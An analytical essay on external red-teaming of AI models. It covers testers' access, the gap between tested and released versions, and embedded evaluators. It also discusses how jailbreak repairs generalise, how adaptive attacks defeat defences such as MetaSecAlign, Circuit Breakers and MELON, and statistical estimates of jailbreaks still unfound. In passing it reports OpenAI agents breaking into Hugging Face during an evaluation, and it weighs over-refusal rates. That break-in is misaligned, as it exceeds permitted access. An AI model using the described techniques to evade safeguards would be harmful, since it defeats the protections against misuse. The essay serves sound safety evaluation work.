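OpenAI gives testers grey-box access so that they find weaknesses sooner and the company can fix them before launch. More access is better for that purpose, but measuring how much effort an attack would take requires a separate test. A developer could give one team grey-box access to a system and an equally skilled team an ordinary account on the same system, then compare how long their attacks take. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 reports no such comparison.

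Access can also include answers from the developer. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says OpenAI's replies made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. These answers matter most when a test finds nothing, because the tester then needs to know whether the system was sound or the test was set up badly.

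### Testing a different version

A developer keeps changing a model until shortly before release, so outside testers often test a version that the public never gets. METR received an earlier checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a version saved partway through development. METR also evaluated earlier checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini, and UK AISI received "an early version of the safeguards" for those models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received what OpenAI called a representative checkpoint of GPT-5.5. UK AISI also says it examined a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for misalignment.

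Sometimes readers can't tell which model version a result belongs to. During testing of how o3 and o4-mini handled images, OpenAI gave testers several checkpoints of each model, then grouped the results together. A failure in those results may have disappeared before release or appeared only in the last checkpoint.

The clearest case involving safeguards is GPT-5.5. After UK AISI reported its six-hour jailbreak, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times. UK AISI then couldn't check whether the final configuration worked because, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the version provided had a configuration issue. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the issue was in the deployed version, which would be more serious because ordinary users would have had the faulty version too. OpenAI's wording suggests that only the testers had it.

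OpenAI says its launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from a separate set of external red-teaming campaigns. This is somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI already knew about those jailbreaks. The institute that had just jailbroken the system did not get to attack the repaired version before launch.

Late changes can invalidate earlier tests in several ways. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model, because activation patterns differ between models. Further training of the main model might therefore make an unchanged classifier less accurate. Moving a classifier's threshold changes which requests get through, even if the model stays the same. Product features can also create new ways around the guardrails. OpenAI's developer interface let companies attach their own instructions to every prompt sent to o3. OpenAI recognised that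 this could bypass the guardrails, so it trained the model to put OpenAI's instructions first.

Most late changes are meant to make the system safer, so tests of an earlier version will often make the released one look less safe than it is. But changes can also make a model less safe. SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra no longer refused some requests that its predecessors had refused.

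When a model changes after testing, a successful attack on the earlier version remains more useful than a clean result. The developer can replay a known jailbreak against the new checkpoint in minutes. If testers spent three weeks on the earlier checkpoint and found no jailbreak, they would have to search again to learn whether the new one is equally robust, and a developer with a launch date is unlikely to allow another three weeks.

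### Testing after launch

Testing the live product avoids the version problem, at least until the next update. OpenAI is continuing its automated search and some outside assessment of GPT-5.6 after launch. For Astra, it promised a team on call around the clock to investigate new jailbreaks.

Testing after launch also gives testers more time, but attackers can search for jailbreaks during the same period. If an attacker finds a jailbreak on the second day and a tester finds it on the tenth, the attacker has at least eight days to use it before it is fixed. OpenAI reduced that risk for Astra by limiting its advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first. A staged release like this gives a developer some of the benefits of public use while fewer people can do harm, though a small trusted group will also find less than the public would.

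### Rules and pledges

Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, developers of the riskiest models should use independent outside evaluators in most cases and give evaluators adequate time and access. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The effect of these provisions depends heavily on who decides what is adequate, because a week might be enough to find one jailbreak but far too short to check five repairs.

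In September 2026, American developers promised to go further. Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators in Anthropic with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Later that month, both companies signed a White House accord, also voluntary, on using independent auditors or evaluators.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such access, objecting that outsiders often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. This objection concerns a different risk from METR's seemingly opposite complaint about GPT-4.5. Testers need the final configuration to check safeguards against public misuse, but they need to see a model much earlier to assess what it might do inside the company. The paper cites a July 2026 incident that no test of a finished model could have caught,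 in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.

Apollo Research also argues that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every deployment. This applies to jailbreaks too. An outsider sending prompts to one version of a product can't discover that another version lacks a classifier, but an evaluator working inside the company could ask. The argument seems sound, though Apollo Research has a stake in it because it was taking steps to become an embedded evaluator itself.

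Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

Anthropic says evaluators should be independent, meaning they shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture doesn't fit this standard easily. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

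The size of METR's team is another worry. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that the team has six people and will use most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. He calls the arrangement a pilot, which is fair if the aim is to audit the whole company. Six people could still do valuable work on jailbreaks by confirming that outside testers had the right model version and reporting when they didn't.

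OpenAI has been slower and had a rougher start. In autumn 2026 it fired three employees, two of whom said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he's right, outside evaluators may learn less at OpenAI than their formal access suggests, because they get much of the information they need from conversations with staff.

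On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors for a first phase of embedded evaluation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. He notes that OpenAI presented the arrangement as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. He hopes the first phase will lead to the stronger version.

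### What better conditions would leave

Version mismatch is the easiest of these constraints to remove. A developer can freeze the configuration it intends to release, give testers that same version, and postpone the launch if anything changes. Since UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, even two more days with a working copy of the final version would probably have been informative.

If testers find a jailbreak in the frozen version, however, the developer must either release it with a known weakness or repair it and release a version that nobody has attacked. The developer can avoid both only by repairing and retesting the model until a round finds no jailbreaks. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round on GPT-5.6, so a developer following this rule might never have released it. A more practical rule would be to release the model once finding each jailbreak takes skilled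 testers some minimum amount of effort.

Developers also largely control how much access testers get, and the GPT-5.6 tests show how much a developer can give when it wants to. These tests are also the best indication of how far testing conditions explain the outsiders' success. The testers had more than a month, several rounds and an unusually good view of the safeguards, and they still kept finding jailbreaks. Under better conditions, many jailbreaks now found after launch would be found before it, when they do less harm, but testers seem likely to keep finding more.

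More testing time helps least against methods that nobody has invented yet. UK AISI's automated attack did not exist until February 2026, so a developer that had spent all of 2025 testing a model against every known attack would still have had to start testing again after that.

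## Why fixing one jailbreak does not rule out the next

Developers can usually block a jailbreak once they know about it. Whether the fix also stops the next one depends on how similar the two jailbreaks are and how much of the underlying weakness the fix removes.

### From report to repair

The developer starts by reproducing the jailbreak to learn how often it works and which safeguard failed. OpenAI asks its outside red-teamers for full transcripts of their attacks so its staff can repeat them.

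Staff then produce variants, because an attacker whose prompt stops working will probably reword it before giving up. They use the variants to retrain the main model or a classifier, then attack the repaired system again. A thorough retest includes the original jailbreak, variants of it and a search for new methods. It also includes ordinary requests, to find out how many honest users the repair will block.

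Some jailbreak fixes cover more than others. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to pick a certain lock, but gives full instructions when the user asks for them as dialogue in a play. The developer could fix that one instance by blocking the prompt. It could fix a family of jailbreaks by training a classifier to catch any request that uses fiction to get lock-picking instructions. Or it could find and fix the cause, which may be that the model judges a request by its setting rather than by what the answer would let someone do. Correcting that would also stop requests that pose as history lessons or software tests.

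Anthropic tried to fix a cause of jailbreaks when it switched to a classifier that reads the whole exchange. Cunningham and colleagues had found two families of attack on the older design, and both were harder to catch because separate classifiers judged the question and the answer. The team could have trained the old classifiers on more examples of each family, but it replaced the design. In the bounties that followed, high-risk jailbreaks per query fell by about half, but people kept finding jailbreaks with other causes, which nobody had identified when the team chose the new design.

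### Evidence that repairs generalise

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how well defences generalise from very few examples. They took one successful example of each of six published jailbreak strategies, had a language model write 1,000 variants per strategy, and compared five ways of using those variants to protect three models.

Retraining the classifier that screened users' prompts worked best. It cut the success rate of the same strategies by 99.6%, and of unseen variants by 93.6%. Text-matching rules written by a language model also did well against the original strategies, but they lost much more of their effect on unseen variants than the classifier did, as one would expect from a repair that blocks particular wording. The classifier also worked much better when its training data included generated variants. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time after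 the team retrained it on the full set with those variants, compared with about 12% after retraining on repeated copies of the original examples.

However, the team chose the unseen variants in advance, and nobody attacked the retrained classifier while watching how it responded. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew the repair method might design attacks around it. They also assume that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak after it happens. They expect rapid repair to work best where an attacker needs many exchanges with the model, because a single very harmful answer leaves no time for a repair.

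Later work has mostly supported frequent updates. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that existing guardrails stopped as few as 12% of attacks of a kind they hadn't trained on, whereas its own guardrail stopped all of them after a median of two updates. *DARWIN* (2026) describes a guardrail that keeps training against a changing attacker model. In its developers' own tests, it caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe inputs across nine benchmarks.

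*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) points out that those benchmarks stay the same while attacks change. The paper describes a guardrail in commercial use that went through six rounds of updates. Its experiments cover six threats that came up along the way: three new jailbreak techniques and three kinds of harmful content that the guardrail didn't yet cover. Generalising from old jailbreaks, however well, wouldn't necessarily have helped with the last three, because somebody first had to decide that the content was harmful.

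The best evidence from a leading commercial model is GPT-6 Astra's refusal of 91.5% of OpenAI's cyber jailbreaks, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 59%, since half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI hadn't used in training. OpenAI doesn't discuss the two halves separately, but the total sets a limit. Even if Astra refused every prompt from the familiar attacker, it must have refused at least

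2 × 91.5% − 100% = 83%

of those from the unfamiliar one. So the training did carry over to an attacker it hadn't included, although the same company built or chose both attackers and told both to break GPT models.

Astra's prompt injection results give some idea of how well training against an automated attacker protects a model from outsiders' attacks. Against GPT-Red, the kind of automated attacker that OpenAI also used in training, the failure rate fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra, an eighteenfold drop. Against 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. That is about a threefold drop, or about 3.5-fold per attempt if the attempts are independent. The tests differ in other ways, but I would expect a larger improvement against GPT-Red if training helps most against attacks that resemble the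 training attacks.

### When attackers study the repair

Repairs look much weaker when attackers can adapt to them. Nasr and colleagues retested 12 published defences, three of which worked by training a model on known attacks, which is roughly what a developer does after a jailbreak report. Static attacks had succeeded against one of these three, MetaSecAlign, 2% of the time, but the team's adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. The adaptive attack succeeded every time against another of the three, Circuit Breakers.

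Other kinds of defence did little better:

| Defence | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|
| Two that add or rearrange instructions in the prompt | Above 95% |
| Three separate detectors | Above 90% |
| A fourth detector, PIGuard | 71% |
| MELON, a hidden check, with the attacker unaware of it | 76% |
| MELON, with the attacker fully informed | 95% |

The MELON result suggests that keeping a repair secret helps somewhat, but not enough to rely on.

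The team also ran a contest with more than 500 people. Together, the contestants succeeded in every scenario in a selected subset, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of them. A developer that retested its repairs with that search alone would have wrongly passed nearly a third of those scenarios.

These results are consistent with Astra's. Nasr and colleagues draw a parallel with image classifiers. Training classifiers on a fixed collection of attacks failed, but generating new attacks throughout training gave meaningful protection, at least against the kinds of attack used in training. OpenAI's training with GPT-Red is closer to the second approach, which could explain both why Astra was so much more robust and why OpenAI's search for new techniques still found jailbreaks.

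The team also gave its attackers generous computing power, because it was testing whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. A repair that increased the time needed for an attack from an hour to a week might therefore look worthless in this study, though it would be very useful to a developer.

### Why the supply may not run out

If a model never changed, repeated repairs might eventually eliminate the jailbreaks people can find, as some researchers think happens with software bugs. But developers replace their models every few months, and each replacement can do things the old one couldn't.

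A model that reads another language well can answer harmful questions in that language. Support for longer prompts and tools also gives attackers more options. One of the six strategies in *Rapid Response* depends on long prompts, and OpenAI's threat analysis for Astra describes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools into something harmful. A classifier that checks one chat at a time is unlikely to detect this.

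The number of combinations can grow faster than the number of features. With 20 ways to disguise a request, 10 languages and 5 tools (all invented figures), there are 1,000 combinations, and a sixth tool adds another 200. Most of these won't matter if the safeguards have learned to recognize harmful help in any form, but if they have learned only particular forms, the developer has another 200 combinations to check for each new tool.

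Better models may also make old jailbreaks more useful. Disguising a request often makes the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions under two attacks, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other. A more capable model might lose less accuracy, so a jailbreak that produced mostly nonsense on one model could produce usable help on its successor.

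Repairs can also get lost between versions, as may have happened with GPT-6.2 Astra, which resisted jailbreaks less well than its predecessor.

But developers also benefit from new abilities. Anthropic built its later classifiers from newer Claude models, and Astra was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and harder to jailbreak. New abilities give attackers more to try, but whether attackers find more working jailbreaks depends on how quickly the safeguards improve.

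### What the impossibility results prove

Two theoretical papers give reasons to think that no series of fixes will prevent every jailbreak. Each relies on assumptions that real systems only partly meet.

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied behaviours that training makes rare but doesn't remove. They treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part:

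P = α × P_bad + (1 − α) × P_good

Here P is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text, and α is the weight of the bad part. Safety training makes α very small. A prompt is evidence about which part is producing the text, so if each sentence of the prompt is more typical of the bad part than of the good one, the continuation shifts towards the bad part, just as evidence shifts the odds in Bayes' rule.

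Suppose α is one in a million and each sentence doubles the odds of the bad part. After 20 sentences the odds are about even, because 2^20 is roughly a million. After seven more, the probability of the bad part is about 99%. If training made α a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only about ten more sentences, since the required length grows with the logarithm of 1/α. So the theorem implies that training which only makes a behaviour rarer leaves fairly short prompts that bring it back.

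The proof requires that the bad part keeps some weight, that the two parts remain distinguishable by at least a fixed amount from sentence to sentence, and that the model accepts a long enough prompt. Nobody knows how well the mixture describes a real chatbot. The theorem also covers only the model, not the safeguards around it. A separate classifier should notice a prompt full of text typical of bad behaviour, and a developer can ban an account that keeps sending such prompts. Even when a model behaves badly, the instructions it gives may be wrong.

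Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, no filter with substantially less computing power than the model can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. A harmful request can be hidden in something like a locked box that takes an hour to open. The model has an hour, but the filter has only a minute and can't distinguish the box from one holding a harmless request. The proof relies on standard kinds of cryptographic assumptions, namely that certain puzzles have no shortcut. The paper also gives a related result for filters that check answers, under further assumptions.

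The proof matters for real systems because developers want filters that use little computing. Anthropic's final classifier system added only 3.5% as much computing as its older one did. But Ball and colleagues proved only that such models exist, and their proof concerns filters that sit outside the model. Anthropic's linear probe and OpenAI's activation classifiers read the model's internal computations, so they may detect a request after the model has unpacked it. The main proof therefore doesn't cover them, though attackers can fool probes too. A developer can also give the filter more computing, or refuse any prompt that the filter can't read.

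Both papers therefore support the claim that jailbreaks will probably always exist, which OpenAI and Anthropic already accept. Neither paper gives the number of hours a person without inside knowledge would need to find a jailbreak, or how long it would keep working. These figures matter because a model that can be jailbroken may still be protected well enough if finding a jailbreak takes longer than the developer takes to detect and stop the attempt.

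### The price of closing gaps

A developer could stop every jailbreak by refusing every request. OpenAI's biology tests show how far the balance between blocking attacks and answering honest questions has moved from model to model. The scores for the models themselves, without their classifiers, are:

| Model | Safe responses to severe prompts | Benign prompts without needless refusal |
|---|---|---|
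| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.4 was safer than GPT-5.2 but refused about twice as many benign prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol was then slightly less safe but refused far fewer benign prompts. Astra did better than GPT-5.5 on both measures, so better training can improve both at once. At any given level of skill, though, a developer still has to choose how to balance safety against needless refusals.

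Anthropic's classifiers improved in a similar way. Refusals of real traffic fell from 0.38%, a rate that Cunningham and colleagues say had limited the system's use, to 0.05%. The new design accounts for only part of the drop, because the team's rebuilt version of the older design already refused just 0.073%. The final system also refused slightly more than the two-stage version before it, which refused 0.036%.

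A rate of 0.05% sounds negligible, but most of the people refused may be honest. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is truly dangerous and the classifier catches all of these. Out of 100,000 requests it refuses 50, and 49 of those came from people who meant no harm. (The one in 100,000 is invented, but dangerous requests would have to be far more common to change the conclusion.)

Safeguards are more likely to hinder legitimate work in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders need much of the same help. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and accepts that this "can create friction for benign users". Users of ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. That seems a sensible compromise for routine work, though it doesn't help a defender who needs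 the stronger model. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the extra blocked activity was harmless.

Astra's test results show how much capability defenders can lose to safeguards. In one test, the model had to write proof-of-concept exploits, which security teams use to check whether a flaw is real and decide how urgently to fix it. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with the default safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue, the access that OpenAI gives to approved defenders. For authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, the completion rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Defenders who pass vetting regain most of the lost capability, but a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software may never apply.

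Repairs can increase the share of traffic a system blocks over time. If each of 20 repairs blocked another 0.015% of traffic, a system that initially blocked 0.05% would end up blocking 0.35%, close to the rate that made Anthropic's first classifiers hard to use. Peng and colleagues avoided most of this increase by resetting the classifier's threshold after retraining, so that it refused about as much as before. A developer that does the same has to check that the reset hasn't made older jailbreaks work again, which is another reason to keep replaying them.

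## Estimating the failures a search has missed

A developer that has fixed every jailbreak it knows about would still like to know how many are left. Ecologists similarly estimate how many species a survey missed, and software engineers estimate how many bugs remain. Some of their methods could work on jailbreaks, but all of them assume that the search samples failures in some regular way, and people trying to break a system rarely search like that.

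### A thousand attempts without a success

Suppose that every attempt has the same chance p of success, and that one attempt's result doesn't affect another's. The probability that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that would still produce a clean result one time in twenty, solve

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and treat 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the success rate.

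FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak, so the upper bound on the success rate is 0.3%. If the true rate were that high, another 100,000 attacks from the same program would produce about 300 universal jailbreaks, and the toolkit's roughly 100 million combinations would contain about 300,000. The true number may well be zero, but 1,000 attempts are too few to establish that. FAR.AI would need three million attempts without a success to lower the bound to one in a million.

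The bound also covers only attacks that the same program assembles. With the same building blocks, FAR.AI's expert did about 12 times better than the program on Grok 4.5 and 26 times better on Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 500 of the expert's attacks failed on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is probably the more informative result. If those attempts were independent, the expert's success rate was below 0.6%. If expertise also multiplied the odds by 12 on this model, the success rate of the program's random attacks would be below 0.05%. Neither figure covers adaptive attacks or the attacks that FAR.AI says in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* it deliberately held back.

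The rule assumes that attempts are independent, which is true for a program that picks inputs at random but not for a human red-teamer. Someone who sends 100 small variations on one bad idea has made closer to one attempt than to 100, so the 198,000 queries in Anthropic's last classifier bounty can't be used as n.

### What a clean test is worth

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how much testing could show about software that must almost never fail, such as the software in an airliner. They imagined an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then watches the software run for t₀ hours without a failure. For this observer, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

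t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a test without failures gives even odds of an equally long run without failures afterwards. Civil aviation commonly requires less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To be 50% confident of a billion hours without failure, this observer would have to test for a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years.

The same formula gives a rough idea of how much assurance a clean red-teaming result provides. Suppose experts spend 4,000 hours on a model and find no universal jailbreak. The odds are then even that another 4,000 expert hours would find one. By the rough estimate given earlier for ChatGPT, the public supplies that much in about 17 weeks, so the model has about even odds of getting through its first four months without anyone finding a universal jailbreak. This assurance is useful, but it's much weaker than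 many readers would infer from a statement that testers attacked a model for thousands of hours and found nothing.

An observer who already has good reasons to trust the software can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from those reasons and not from the test. A good track record also helps less than one might expect. If a method of building software has worked n times out of n, an observer who began with no opinion should put the probability that it works again at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After three robust models in a row, the fourth has an 80% chance of being robust, assuming it is like the others.

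Repairs make missed failures harder to estimate, because each one changes the system being tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can do unlimited damage, and that developers can seemingly become confident in a fix only by running the software for a long time afterwards without failures. A developer that updates its safeguards every few weeks never builds up a long failure-free record on any one version.

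They concluded that better statistics wouldn't solve the problem, because there isn't enough evidence. One response is to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be that reliable. The British nuclear industry's guidelines at the time didn't let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so any further reliability had to come from separate protections. For a chatbot, the equivalent protections would be account monitoring and bans, along with whatever makes a weapon hard to build even with good instructions.

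### Kinds of jailbreak that turn up once

When a search does find failures, the repeats contain information about what is missing. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method that came out of his work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. The Good–Turing estimate is

chance that the next find is a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ all finds

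If testers report 40 jailbreaks, and 12 kinds have only one report each, the estimated chance that the next report will be of a new kind is 12 ÷ 40, or 0.30. The reasoning is that any of the 40 reports, chosen at random, can be treated as the last to arrive. It would have been of a new kind only if no other report matched it, which is true of 12 of them.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this method to fuzzing, in which one program feeds another huge numbers of randomly altered inputs and checks for crashes. It treated each path through the code as a species. In one example, a fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs on an image library after 12 hours, and 447 paths had come up exactly once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million, or one new path every minute and a half. No input had crashed the library, and any crash would have counted as a new species,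 so 7 in a million was also an upper bound on the chance that the next input would crash it.

A related formula, Chao1, estimates the total number of kinds. With a large sample, it is

total ≈ kinds found + (kinds seen once)² ÷ (2 × kinds seen twice)

After 12 hours the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, with 447 seen once and 70 seen twice, which gives an estimated total of about 6,370. After 24 hours, the coverage Böhme reports implies a total of only about 5,200. But by the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, more than the 24-hour estimate of all it could ever find. Both estimates were fairly close, within about 20% of the final figure, but they drew on tens of millions of inputs.

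Forty jailbreaks are far too few for this kind of accuracy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee for the Good–Turing estimate that holds however common or rare the various kinds are. With N finds, the error is at most

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln 80 ÷ N)

with 95% confidence. For 40 finds this comes to 0.83, so an estimate of 0.30 rules out almost nothing. This is a worst case, and the real error would usually be much smaller, but about 2,600 finds are needed to guarantee an error below 0.1. Gray Swan's contest on AI agents, with its 62,000 successes, has enough finds. Anthropic's bounties, which produced at most a few dozen serious jailbreaks each, don't.

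The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. If every differently worded prompt is its own kind, all 40 reports are unique, and the estimate is 1. If the testers sort the reports into a few broad families, almost no kind appears only once, and the estimate is close to 0. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies the same statistic to other data, warns that keeping paraphrases separate inflates the estimate of what is unseen. An estimate based on FAR.AI's Gemini jailbreaks could be inflated in this way, because they share a small set of components. Developers could sensibly count two jailbreaks as the same kind if one repair stops both.

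Even with a good rule, the method assumes that finds arrive like random draws, with each kind as likely to come up tomorrow as today. A bounty that pays only for new methods discourages people from reporting repeats, which makes the unseen part look too large. Fixing jailbreaks quickly has the same effect, because a jailbreak that the developer blocks after the first report can't turn up again. In an open contest, people copy templates that work, and the repeats make the unseen part look too small.

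Searchers also learn as they go, so a fuzzer that builds on its earlier results becomes more likely to find a given error. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this adaptive bias and proposes new estimators to allow for it. The problem had already shown up in Böhme's example. A forecast made ten minutes into the run predicted that the fuzzer would have reached 71.7% of the library's code by fifteen minutes, but it had reached 83.3%. A fuzzer learns by fixed rules that someone can write down, whereas nobody has such rules for a red-teamer who reads a new paper overnight and comes back with a different approach.

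### Two teams with some finds in common

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, letting them go and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Two red teams can do the same with failures:

total ≈ (first team's finds × second team's finds) ÷ finds in common

Suppose one team finds 20 failures and another finds 15, with 6 in common. The second team found 6 of the first team's 20, or 30%. If it also found 30% of the failures the first team missed, its 15 finds are 30% of the total, so there are about 50 failures. Together the teams have found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 of them, so about 21 remain.

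With so few matches, the result is fragile. If the teams had only 3 finds in common, the estimate would be 100.

A bigger problem is that some failures are easier to find than others. Suppose that any competent team would have found 5 of the 6 shared failures. Finding those 5 doesn't show how well the teams search for hard ones. Without them, the first team found 15 hard failures and the second found 10, with one in common, so there are about 15 × 10 ÷ 1 = 150 hard failures and 155 failures in all. The counts of 20, 15 and 6 are the same as before, but the estimate of failures still to be found rises from 21 to 126. When both teams find the same failures easier than the rest, the simple formula underestimates the total, sometimes by a lot.

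Littlewood and Strigini describe the same effect in programs that separate teams write to do the same job. In experiments, these programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent, so one program could make up for another's failure less often than people had hoped. One reason is that some inputs are difficult for any program, so a failure in one makes a failure in another more likely.

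The formula can also overestimate the total. If one team works mostly in foreign languages and the other mostly with software tools, they may find few of the same failures even when few remain undiscovered. Fixing failures between the two searches has the same effect. Researchers have measured how often independent finders discover the same ordinary software bugs, but no developer has published two teams' complete lists of jailbreaks for the same version of a model.

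### When finds slow down

If a developer fixes each failure as testers find it, later failures usually take longer to find. Engineers use models of reliability growth to turn this slowdown into a forecast. Littlewood and Strigini give an example from the testing of a command and control system:

| Failures so far | Total running time | Estimated average time to next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
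| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

From the first row to the last, total running time rose almost twelvefold, but the time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They explain this by differences in how often faults cause trouble. The frequent ones show up early and get fixed. The rarer ones that remain take longer to find, and fixing them prevents fewer failures. In data they cite from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

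One common model is a power curve, in which the number of finds after t hours is a × t^b. When b is less than 1, finds slow down, and the average wait for the next one is

t ÷ (b × finds so far)

Suppose a red team finds 4 jailbreaks in its first 100 hours and 8 in its first 400. Four times the effort doubled the number of jailbreaks found, so b is 0.5, and the next one should take about 400 ÷ (0.5 × 8) = 100 hours to find. For attackers to need about 1,000 hours to find another, the team would have to search for 40,000 hours in total and fix the roughly 80 jailbreaks it found.

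Another standard model assumes a fixed number of failures that are all equally hard to find. For the same red team, this model gives a total of about 9, so only one is left. Both curves pass exactly through the two data points. A longer record would help tell them apart, and the power curve seems more realistic because failures differ in difficulty. But a falling rate of finds doesn't by itself show whether the search is nearly finished or has a very long way to go.

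A forecast of this kind also requires testers to keep up a steady effort with the same methods. The hourly number of jailbreaks at DEF CON 32 depended on the prize rules, and a bounty may stop turning up failures because the best testers have moved to another one. A new method can also make failures easy to find again.

### The price of the next bug

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured the slowdown by running two popular fuzzers on nearly 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Finding the same bugs in half the time took twice as many machines. With 512 machines instead of one, the time to find a fixed set of known vulnerabilities fell from 5 hours 40 minutes to under a minute. However, each additional new bug found in the same time multiplied the number of machines needed. If each new bug requires twice as many machines, ten more bugs require 2^10,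 or about 1,000 times as many.

The researchers modeled the extra machines by recording real runs and compressing the timestamps, as if every machine could share its discoveries at once. Real machines would lose time coordinating, so the same search would take more computing. In simulations, the same pattern appeared when a few bugs were common and a great many were rare. It wouldn't appear if all bugs were equally easy to find, or if only one were left.

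If jailbreaks follow this pattern, a developer benefits from searching hard. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google stops finding bugs with 25,000 machines, then uses 100 times as many for a month and finds and fixes five more. An attacker with the same tools would then need another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines, to find five unknown bugs in a month, and might find fewer. Few attackers could afford that. This supports the convergence reading, at least where attackers use the developer's methods.

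But an attacker with a better method doesn't need this much effort. One security practitioner, asked about the results, replied that better tools can reduce the effort of finding a bug by orders of magnitude. Similarly, GPT-Red and UK AISI's automated attack both succeeded against AI models where most human attempts had failed. In both cases, a projection of the effort needed based on the human results would have been badly wrong.

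### The tester's odds and the attacker's

All these estimates concern how often failures occur on inputs the tester chooses. An attacker chooses different inputs, and doesn't choose them at random.

Suppose that only one of FAR.AI's 100 million combinations works on a certain model. A program that picks combinations at random has a 1 in 100 million chance of hitting it on each try, so any practical test will almost certainly miss it. If somebody then posts the combination on a forum, everyone who copies it will succeed on the first try. The estimate of the random success rate is still correct, because the model hasn't changed, but it is no longer a good guide to the risk.

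In general, if an attacker is at most k times as likely as the tester to try any particular attack, the rule of three becomes

attacker's success rate ≤ k × 3/n

After 1,000 clean random attempts, a k of 26 (FAR.AI's expert on Gemini) gives a bound of 7.8%. At a k of about 330, the bound reaches 100% and the test provides no information. In the forum example, k is 100 million. No test of the model can reveal k, because k depends on what attackers know.

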